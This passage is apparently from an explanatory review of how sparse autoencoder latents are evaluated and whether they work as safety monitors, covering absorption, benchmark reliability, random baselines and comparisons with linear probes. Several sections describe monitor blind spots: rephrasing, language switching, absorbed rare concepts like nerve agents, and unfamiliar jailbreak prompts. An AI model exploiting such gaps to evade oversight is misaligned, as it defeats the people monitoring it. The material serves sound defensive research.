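The latents caused most of the failures, rather than GPT-4.1-mini writing passages that weren't really similar. To check this, Tian and colleagues mixed 62 of the failed passages with genuine and unrelated ones and had people rate them without knowing which was which. The raters judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the latent's own examples, compared with 83% of the genuine ones.

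About 6% of the well-scoring latents therefore had poor sensitivity. The figure for the whole SAE could be higher, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude latents with too few examples and latents that stopped responding when the surrounding text was cut short, which left only 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled. The test also can't show that a latent covers a whole concept. A latent labelled "harmful requests" might respond only to questions about poison. Its examples and the new passages would then all be about poison, so it could get a perfect score while missing every request for malware.

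Sensitivity also fell as dictionary width increased, from an average of 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Karvonen and colleagues, however, found that automated interpretability generally improves with width. A developer who chooses a wider SAE may therefore get clearer labels on latents that miss more cases.

Attackers can also rephrase their requests. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studied SAEs that keep only the K strongest latents on each token, and found that some latents, especially rare ones, stopped activating when the wording changed but the meaning didn't. These latents were close to the cut-off, so a small change in wording could push them below it.

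With real language models, researchers have to estimate recall from examples, because nobody has a complete list of the concepts in an activation. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so it can calculate the precision and recall of each latent directly.

### Sparse probing

In sparse probing, researchers start with a concept and look for latents that match it. Karvonen and colleagues use 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a biography describes a nurse or whether code is in Python. They run each text through the SAE and average each latent's strength over the tokens. They then keep the one, two or five latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, and train a simple classifier on those alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts.

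If one latent is enough for high accuracy, the SAE has a latent that closely matches the concept. If accuracy is much higher with five, the concept is probably spread over several latents, and a person would have to read them together. As a baseline, Karvonen and colleagues trained the same classifier on individual numbers from the raw activation and got an accuracy of 0.65 in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. All their SAEs did significantly better.

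This score is relevant to a monitor that watches a single latent, but the usual tasks concern professions, product reviews and news topics rather than attacks. A developer would need labelled examples of attacks to test for them, and could use the same examples to train an ordinary linear probe. Accuracy can also be high when a classifier misses many positive examples. At least 20% of the examples in each task are positive. If exactly 20% are, a classifier that misses a quarter of them and raises no false alarms is still 95% accurate. Because the test averages over each text, it also doesn't show whether the latent was active every time the concept came up.

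### Feature absorption

Some gaps in a latent's activity come from feature absorption, which happens because SAEs are trained to use few latents at a time. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of an SAE with one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can encode the first letter in the "short" latent and leave the general one inactive.

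A small calculation shows why training encourages a single latent to combine two features. Suppose the direction for "starts with S" is (1, 0), the direction for "short" is (0, 1), and the activation on the word "short" is (1, 1). Two separate latents need a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) gives the same reconstruction with a strength of 1.41, so it has a lower sparsity penalty and a lower L0. Measures of reconstruction can't detect the change because the error is zero in both cases.

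The "starts with S" latent might then be active on 95% of words that start with S and inactive on an arbitrary 5%. The words that activate it most strongly would all start with S, so its description would look right and its automated interpretability score could be close to perfect.

Researchers usually measure absorption with first letters, because the right answer is known for every word. In SAEBench, the procedure begins with a linear probe for each letter, trained on the raw activations. The probe's direction $p$ serves as the reference for how the model represents that letter. Sparse probing then identifies the main latent for the letter, or several if each extra one improves the classification enough. On words that the probe classifies correctly, the test compares how much the main latents and the others contribute along $p$:

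$$\text{absorption} = \frac{C_{\text{other}}}{C_{\text{other}} + C_{\text{main}}}$$

Each $C$ is a sum over the latents in its group, where each latent adds its strength times the overlap between its direction and $p$. The test counts other latents only when the main ones contribute less than the activation's own value along $p$. If the main latent contributes 1 and the others contribute 3, absorption on that word is 75%. In a simpler case from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the main latent is fully active on seven words out of ten and other latents take over completely on the remaining three, so the score is 30%.

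*A is for Absorption* (2024), which introduced the measure, found that latents that seemed to track first letters varied widely in precision and recall. None of the SAEs it tested matched the linear probe.

First letters don't themselves matter for safety, but absorption can occur wherever one concept implies another. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts. In a monitor, a general latent for "weapons" might fail to activate on text about nerve agents because a more specific latent had absorbed it. The monitor would then work on ordinary examples but miss a kind of weapon the operator particularly wanted to catch. The operator could fix this by monitoring both latents, but would have to know about the second one.

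A low absorption score doesn't rule out other gaps. The score counts a miss only if other latents make up for it, so it is zero when the SAE has dropped the information altogether. Computing the score also requires a reliable probe for the concept, and a developer who has such a probe could use it as the alarm.

### Changing one thing at a time

Investigators sometimes change a latent's strength to see how the model behaves, much as Anthropic's team subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested. The result is hard to interpret if the change also affects something else. RAVEL, an older test that Karvonen and colleagues include in SAEBench, uses facts about cities and Nobel laureates to measure these side effects.

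One task in RAVEL is to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan while it still gives French as the local language. The test runs the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" through the SAE and learns which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris. It then decodes the altered latents, puts the result back into the model and has it complete sentences about Paris. The cause score is how often the country changes as intended, and the isolation score is how often the other facts stay the same. RAVEL reports the average of the two, so it's worth asking for both scores. An edit that changes the country every time but corrupts the language half the time averages 75%, the same as an edit that scores 75% on both.

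RAVEL is relevant to audits that involve steering a model. It doesn't measure how well latents would work as alarms, because changing a few latents can alter the model's answer even if the concept is spread over many others. A latent that works well for steering could still be inactive on much of the text where its concept appears.

Two further tests require a more complete set of latents, because they remove a concept by setting latents to zero, which is called ablation. Spurious correlation removal, or SCR, starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. For example, Karvonen and colleagues train one to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it relies partly on gender. They set the latents most closely linked to gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set of people:

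$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, and the ideal classifier is one trained directly on profession. If ablation raises accuracy from 65% to 80% and the ideal is 95%, the score is 0.5. Monitors can also learn the wrong feature. Smith and colleagues found that only the harmless prompts in one of their training sets contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect question marks instead of harmful intent.

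Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several classes, each with its own probe. It sets the latents for one class to zero and compares the accuracy lost by that class's probe with the average loss across the other probes. If that probe loses 30 percentage points and the others lose an average of 2, the difference is 28 points. This is relevant to attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a model without harming the rest, but TPP measures only the effect on probes, not how the model behaves afterwards.

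SCR and TPP both test groups of latents, typically 20 at a time in the main results of Karvonen and colleagues. A group can do well even if each latent misses many occurrences of the concept, as long as others in the group activate on the occurrences it misses. An operator who picked one latent from the group as an alarm would still have to measure that latent's recall.

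## Testing whether the scores themselves can be trusted

A developer may find that a cheaper SAE and a more expensive one differ by a few hundredths on one of these scores. That difference is meaningful only if it is larger than the score's chance variation and if better SAEs do score higher. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) investigates both conditions for six of the scores in SAEBench. One of them, sae-probes, is a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

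### How large a gap has to be

Most of the tests involve some chance. Automated interpretability, for example, scores 1,000 latents picked at random. Chanin ran each test five times with different random seeds on one SAE, which has about 65,000 latents and reads Gemma 2 2B. The SAE stayed the same, so any change in its score was noise. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five results, the smallest difference that one can trust after testing two SAEs once each is

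$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores contain noise. The 2.78 is the usual factor for 95% confidence when the standard deviation comes from five runs. If two SAEs were equally good, a gap larger than this threshold would appear about one time in twenty.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
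| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Original sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Original sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, average of cause and isolation | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
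| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

A gap of 0.02 would be convincing on sae-probes but meaningless on TPP with 50 latents, where the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. Another SAE would need to score above 0.177 on TPP for a single run to show that it was better.

On RAVEL, the cause and isolation scores each varied by about 0.02 between runs, but their average varied by only 0.001, so one must have risen whenever the other fell. An auditor who asks for the two scores separately, because the average can hide side effects, should therefore ask for them from several runs.

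These thresholds are rules of thumb. Chanin repeated the exercise on three other SAEs, including one for Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the noise could differ by a factor of about two. The thresholds also cover only noise in the test, not the additional noise from retraining the same SAE with a different seed.

### Telling SAEs apart

To find out which scores can distinguish SAEs, Chanin trained four on Gemma 2 2B and scored each at 28 points during training. The four were a sparser and a denser version of each of two designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of tokens instead of on each token. Matryoshka also trains smaller sections of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by themselves.

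Chanin then divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the jitter in each SAE's score from one point to the next. This ratio was 14.2 for squared error, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, and 1.8 for automated interpretability. It was 1.0 for RAVEL's cause score, so the differences between SAEs were no larger than the jitter.

Developers usually have to choose between SAEs that are much more alike, so Chanin also trained four variants of Matryoshka that differed in a single setting, with three training seeds for each. The choice of variant explained more than 20% of the variation in only seven of 34 scores, a share that noise alone would almost never produce. Four of the seven came from the reconstruction test, and the others were two versions of sae-probes and RAVEL's average. The four variants ranked in the same order on squared error for every seed. On SCR with 10 latents,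 a different variant ranked first for each seed, though random rankings would produce that result more than a third of the time.

The scores also ranked the SAEs less consistently when the SAEs were similar. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. A developer who tries two settings and adopts the one with the better SCR score may just be picking the training run that scored higher by chance.

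Reconstruction error probably separates SAEs so clearly because training minimizes it directly. The test also averages over many tokens and doesn't require sampling latents or training a classifier. But a precise score can still rank the worse SAE higher, so these advantages don't make reconstruction error the right thing to measure.

SCR and TPP have a more basic problem, which is that they sometimes fell as SAEs trained. A measure of quality should rise during training, as the scores for reconstruction, probing and automated interpretability did. TPP with 50 or more latents fell for all four SAEs in the first set. SCR with 10 latents, the usual setting, fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.03 to 0.07 per billion tokens.

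### Activations with known features

Checking a score against the truth requires knowing the true features. *SynthSAEBench* builds artificial activations from 16,384 known features, each with a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions. For each activation, it picks about 34 features on average, gives each a strength and adds them up. A few features are common and most are rare. About two-thirds belong to hierarchies, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, just as a golden retriever is always a dog. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because real SAEs are probably also too narrow to hold everything a model represents.

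Two measures then compare an SAE's latents with the true features. The first pairs latents with features one to one and averages the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The second treats each latent as a detector of its closest feature and computes its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector.

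Matryoshka SAEs scored best on both measures despite reconstructing relatively poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but matched the true features badly, so a developer who chose by explained variance would have picked the wrong SAE. When the features overlapped more, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved while its match with the true features got worse.

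The best F1 for any SAE was about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.97 for the 4,096 most common features. The probes had labels, so this isn't a fair comparison of training methods, but it is relevant to someone choosing a detector. Every concept in this test is a direction, so the SAEs' lower scores here can't be explained by concepts that aren't directions, which is one possible explanation for their poor results on real models.

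Chanin used the same data to test the scores on 35 SAEs of five designs, with artificial probing tasks such as "is feature 1,347 active?" The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the two measures of true quality. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score and the measure rank the SAEs in the same order, and −1 would mean the reverse order.

| Score | Correlation with match of directions | Correlation with F1 |
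|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Probing, four latents | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Probing, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Probing therefore ranks SAEs roughly correctly by how well their directions match the true ones. It's a much poorer guide to whether latents are active at the right times, which is what matters for an alarm. Chanin attributes this to the classifier in a probing test setting its own cut-off, which lets it filter out weak activity in the wrong places. An operator who treats any activity as an alarm would get false positives from all of that weak activity.

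The probing scores also cluster near the maximum. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single-feature tasks, although their direction-match scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A developer who required a probing score of 0.99 would have approved almost all of them.

SCR seems to perform reasonably well with 10 latents, but Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On three variants of the artificial data, SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though each variant had only five trained SAEs. Chanin recommends dropping both SCR and TPP. Chanin could not include automated interpretability and RAVEL in this test because they need real language, so how well they agree with true quality remains unknown.

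### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues simplified the task in one respect by giving the SAEs exactly as many latents as there were features. Their artificial activations had 100 dimensions and 3,200 features, of which 20 were active on average, and they set the SAEs' L0 to 20 as well. They tested four designs: BatchTopK, Matryoshka, JumpReLU (which learns a separate cut-off for each latent) and TopK (which keeps a fixed number of latents on every token).

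In the more realistic version, some features were active on about one activation in 16 and others on only one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three 7–9%, almost all of them common ones.

An SAE can miss many features with little effect on its score, partly because some features are active far more often than others. The distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used implies that the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, and the rarest half for less than 1%. An SAE could miss every feature in that half and its explained variance would hardly change. In a real model, the concepts an investigator cares about most, such as nerve agents, could easily be among the rare ones.

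Frequency is only part of the explanation. When Korznikov and colleagues made all features equally common, the same three designs still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of them. BatchTopK found three of the 3,200 features, while TopK found 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit on every token leaves less room for alternative solutions.

Switching to TopK on this basis would be a mistake, because on real activations it had no such advantage over the random baselines described below. The results for Matryoshka also depend on the setup. It was the best design in *SynthSAEBench*'s experiments, but the worst of four when Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the same artificial data with their own settings and a slightly different measure of recovery.

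Artificial data have other limits. Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, and some concepts may not be single directions. *SynthSAEBench* also warns of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to include. Failures on artificial data are therefore more informative than successes. A score that can't identify a perfect SAE under ideal conditions is unlikely to do so in a real model, but one that can may still fail there.

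### Frozen and partly frozen SAEs

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE could score if part of it never learned anything. They made three kinds of handicapped SAE:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent keeps the random direction it started with, and training adjusts only when the latents are active.
- In the partly frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees.
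- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random, and training adjusts only the cut-offs and the directions.

They report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs. The partly frozen decoder scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for trained SAEs, and 0.73 for editing with RAVEL, against 0.72. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 for probing, against 0.72. Their results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B show that no single baseline did well on everything.

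| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Partly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

"Match" also slightly overstates the result. Korznikov and colleagues trained each kind of SAE three times and made 30 comparisons per score, across two designs, two models and several layers. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of the 30 for probing and 20 of the 30 for editing. With only three runs of each kind, some of the remaining comparisons may have missed a real difference.

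The gaps are still uncomfortably small. The 0.03 difference in probing is below the 0.035 that Chanin found necessary for a single run of the one-latent test, so a developer who tested each SAE once couldn't reliably tell a trained dictionary from one with random directions. The interpretability result is harder to dismiss than it would be in SAEBench, where most test passages don't activate the latent. Half of the passages did in this test, so guessing would score only 0.5.

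Random directions hurt an SAE's scores less than expected, however, because probing and automated interpretability depend only on when latents are active. Chanin demonstrated this by shuffling the directions of a released SAE with 16,000 latents, so that each latent was active at the same times as before but had another latent's direction. Chanin also tested a version with the same L0 but entirely random weights.

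| Score | Original SAE | Directions shuffled | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, average | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

Shuffling made no difference to probing or interpretability, but it ruined editing. So the frozen encoder is the more demanding comparison for those first two scores, and it did worse. Its probing score was 0.64, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. The shuffled SAE would still work as an alarm, which needs only the latents' strengths, but an auditor who used it to steer the model would change the wrong concepts.

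The partly frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature it needs to represent, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. That may be enough to make an edit work. But when Korznikov and colleagues tried a minimum similarity of 0.95 to the starting point, which leaves room for at most about 0.31 to the feature, the editing score fell only to 0.68. So RAVEL can detect an SAE that has learned nothing, but it barely distinguishes well-learned directions from badly learned ones.

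### SAEs trained on random models

Another check is to randomise the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A random model can't write a sentence, so it shouldn't contain any concepts worth finding. Yet in the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores dropped to near chance only in a control that kept the trained model but gave every token a new random representation each time it appeared.

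That last result suggests an explanation. A random network scrambles the same word in much the same way each time, so an SAE can still learn a latent for "charge". The description "the word charge" would then be accurate and score well, but it would describe the text rather than anything the model had learned.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. They computed the entropy of each latent's activity over different tokens, which is zero if the latent is active on only one token and 3 bits if it is equally active on eight. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it stayed lower, and most latents were active on only one or a few tokens.

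Some evidence points the other way. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which interpretability scores did distinguish trained from random models with a single layer, and the gap between trained and random was also larger in their own smaller models. In another study they cite, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They also concede that an SAE might accurately describe the simple things a random network does. On that view the score is correct, but it measures only whether a description fits. An auditor who finds a latent labelled "deception" still has to check that it responds to more than the word "deceive".

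### Different seeds, different latents

If SAEs found the features a model really uses, training the same SAE twice should give roughly the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched each latent in one SAE to a latent in the other, and counted the two as shared if their encoder weights and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their latents for Pythia 160M, but only 30% for Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 latents.

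Adding more seeds helped only slowly. With nine SAEs for the smaller model, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some unmatched latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, but the other SAE in that comparison had no similar latent. An auditor who searches a single SAE could miss a useful latent because of the seed.

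SAEs with the older sparsity penalty showed more overlap than TopK SAEs. Overlap fell as dictionaries got wider and rose with longer training.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a more reassuring interpretation. Several latents may jointly describe a small region of activation space, such as a plane, whose directions can be chosen in many equally good ways. Two SAEs could therefore have different latents but contain the same information. In an artificial test with 100 features, 80 had independent directions and 20 lay in one plane. With a new seed, the 80 reappeared almost every time, while the other 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time.

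This would matter little to a monitor that runs a classifier on many latents at once, because the classifier could use the plane regardless of which directions described it. It would matter more to an auditor who reads latents one by one, since a label would describe an arbitrarily chosen direction. It's hard to see how this could explain a latent as specific as the one for court citations.

Standard scores don't reveal any of this. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction and several other scores were often close to the reference SAEs' scores by 25 to 50 million tokens. But by Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion, a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B shared only 2% of its latents with the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50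 million.

Latents that match only loosely can respond to unrelated text. In one moderately similar pair that Ghosh and colleagues examined, the latent from the SAE trained on less data responded to words about cancer and medical research, while its counterpart in the reference SAE responded to mathematical expressions and code. A developer who switches to an SAE trained on less data should therefore label the new latents from scratch, even if every score is the same as before.

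### Why a fixed pass mark fails

Chanin's probing scores rise during training and put SAEs in roughly the right order, while Korznikov and colleagues find that partly random SAEs score almost as well as trained ones. These findings can both be true because the scores fall in a narrow range. In Chanin's comparison, an SAE with random weights scored 0.744 on five-latent probing and a good one scored 0.858, so everything the good SAE had learned raised the score by only 0.114. A better SAE that gains a few hundredths within that range is still ranked correctly, but a pass mark of 0.70 would accept the random one.

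Compression also makes a cheaper SAE look closer to its reference than it is. Suppose the reference scores 0.858 and a cheaper SAE scores 0.820. The cheaper one seems to keep 96% of the performance. Measured from the score of the random SAE, it keeps

$$\frac{0.820 - 0.744}{0.858 - 0.744} = 67\%$$

of what the reference gained by learning. The random score has to come from the same model, layer and test. Chanin's random SAE got 0.694 for automated interpretability, for instance, but it would probably have scored lower on the balanced test that Korznikov and colleagues used.

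Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines alongside any new design, using several seeds where possible, and comparing the gap on each score separately. A developer who is only comparing two existing SAEs can use an SAE with random weights, which takes far less work because the only thing to set is a cut-off that gives the right L0. This is a weaker check than the partly frozen SAEs because it catches only scores that an SAE can get without learning anything.

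## Whether better scores predict better results on real tasks

Even a precise score that rises during training may not predict how useful an SAE will be. Whether it does is a separate question from whether SAEs do a job better than simpler methods. Suppose a linear probe detects attacks with an AUROC of 0.99, while SAEs that explain 70%, 80% and 90% of the variance reach 0.90, 0.93 and 0.96. All three SAEs do worse than the probe, but choosing the one with the highest explained variance would still give you the best of the three.

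Far fewer experiments have tested whether SAEs with better scores are more useful than whether SAEs beat simpler methods. Comparisons with simpler methods help a developer decide whether to replace an SAE with a probe, but a developer who wants to replace an SAE with a cheaper one needs to know whether the scores predict usefulness.

### SAEs against ordinary classifiers

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared ordinary classifiers with classifiers built on SAE latents on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They expected ordinary classifiers to do better when good data were plentiful, because an SAE loses information. They thought SAEs might have an advantage when data were scarce or unreliable, because a classifier that can only choose among a few meaningful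 latents should be less likely to learn a coincidental pattern in the training examples.

They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and took the activation on the last token of each text. For the SAE classifier, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average strengths differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a linear classifier on those. They compared it with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations, including a linear probe and a small neural network.

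To measure what SAEs add, the researchers imagined a developer who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data and then uses it on new data. They ran this procedure once with only the five ordinary methods and once with SAE classifiers added. The difference in test AUROC is the benefit of having SAEs available. This design prevents the common mistake of picking the best method by its test results. Two of the researchers admit in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAEs had seemed to win on some very noisy datasets only because they had made this mistake.

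With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure chose an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The harder conditions didn't help:

- **Scarce data.** The training sets ranged from 2 to 1,024 examples. Adding SAEs brought no average improvement at any size.
- **Unbalanced data.** The share of positive examples ranged from 5% to 95%, again with no average improvement.
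- **Noisy labels.** Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the labels. This also corrupted the validation data, so they compared a linear probe directly with a 128-latent classifier. On average, the linear probe did better.
- **Shifted data.** They trained on ordinary examples and tested on altered ones, such as translations, for eight tasks. The SAE classifiers often generalised worse than linear probes.

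One task in the last group was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUROC of 0.99 on English test prompts but 0.64 on French ones, because it never activated on the French phrase. An attacker could exploit the same weakness in a monitor by switching languages.

Discarding suspect latents didn't solve the problem, because even the relevant ones were too narrow. The researchers asked a language model to rank eight latents by relevance and kept only the top one. On two of the tasks, this raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it.

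An Anthropic team had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAEs on a biology task. The team used each latent's highest strength anywhere in the prompt instead of its strength on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAEs won on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. They then gave the ordinary methods access to the whole prompt too, with a probe that learns which tokens to weigh most. The SAEs' share of wins fell to 8.7%, which means most of their apparent advantage had come from reading more tokens.

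A commenter on the *Takeaways* post objected that even a perfect SAE might do worse than a probe in this comparison. The researchers used one layer for every task, and the model may not represent every concept there. Some concepts may also combine so many features that no small set of latents could capture them, while a probe can add up any number of weak clues. Someone replied that the choice of layer might favour probes somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference. The objection is a good reason not to use the results to judge whether SAEs find real features. It doesn't affect the choice of a detector, because the probe works better whatever the reason.

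### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

Smith and colleagues chose a task much closer to monitoring. They wanted to detect harmful requests, even when the prompt contained a jailbreak, which is text meant to get a model past its safety training. They also expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar data, for much the same reason as Kantamneni and colleagues.

Their training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. They added four jailbreaks to harmful prompts, and made some dangerous-looking prompts harmless by changing the instruction, for example to "How many words are in the following text". The out-of-distribution test used different sources of prompts, two jailbreaks that were absent from training, and new harmless instructions, such as repeating the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples and the out-of-distribution test had 3,850. The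 activations came from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 out of distribution. Single SAE latents did much worse and couldn't even fit the training data. Classifiers that used about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

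Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. Since a reconstruction uses every active latent, a poor result can't be due to picking too few latents. The table shows how much AUROC these probes lost compared with probes on the original activations.

| SAE | Loss on training data | Loss on familiar test data | Loss out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
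| Further trained on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A developer willing to lose 0.01 AUROC would have accepted either SAE after testing it on familiar data. Out of distribution, the original SAE's loss was about 27 times as large as on familiar data. If the probe on the raw activations ranks one pair of prompts in a thousand incorrectly, a loss of 0.048 raises that to about one pair in twenty. The loss rose sharply for both SAEs, so the increase is unlikely to be noise.

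Familiar data could also have led a developer to choose the SAE that generalises worse. The SAE with extra chat training lost slightly more than the other on familiar prompts but less on unfamiliar ones. The difference is small, and Smith and colleagues suspect that their setup was too noisy to separate similar SAEs, so this is only weak evidence.

The researchers aren't sure why the SAEs did badly. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts. The SAEs may lack some of the directions that matter, or may represent misleading clues just as well as real ones. Misleading clues could explain the pattern in the table, since they work on familiar prompts but fail on prompts from other sources.

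### Steering towards a concept

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes, so that its output expresses some concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a test of this with 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. A method has to bring the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for whether it includes the concept ($C$), follows the instruction ($I$) and is fluent ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean:

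$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three ratings makes the overall score zero. This rule is sensible because it's easy to make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge if the rest of the answer doesn't have to make sense.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than even the difference in means, a very simple method that subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and adds the result to the model's activations. Wu and colleagues also tested detection, using texts that contained a related word in a different sense as difficult negatives. The difference in means was among the best methods for detection, and SAEs again did worse. The supervised methods needed only 144 labelled examples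 per concept.

The concepts came from the published labels of SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly matched it. That should have helped the SAEs, but only if the labels were right. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels explain much of the result. They relabelled latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They checked how well each latent's activity predicted each tag, and kept the 50 best matches that also passed a test of whether the latent affected the model's output.

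With these labels, steering Gemma 2 9B through SAE latents scored close to LoRA on AxBench, and about equal to it on several forums. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Prompting still did better overall, but the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed when measured only on whether the concept appeared in the answer.

The comparison with LoRA favors the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original AxBench concepts and didn't run LoRA on their own concepts, which were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on the old labels. They also kept only the best-matched latents, whereas an investigator who wants to suppress a particular tendency can't switch to another tendency because its latent works better. Still, the result shows that AxBench partly measured the quality of the labels, so a developer who judges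 an SAE by steering with automatically written labels may blame the SAE for a bad label.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

SAEs have been more useful for finding things that nobody had named in advance, such as flaws in a dataset. Smith and colleagues found the stray question marks in their training data by looking at which latents best separated harmful from harmless prompts. They aren't sure they would have found the problem using only linear probes. They then corrected the data for both methods, so some of their linear probes' success was due to the SAE.

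Kantamneni and colleagues found many wrong labels in CoLA, a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels really were ungrammatical. The researchers then had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, the latent agreed with the majority far more often than a linear probe did. This makes sense because the probe was trained on the faulty labels and the latent was not.

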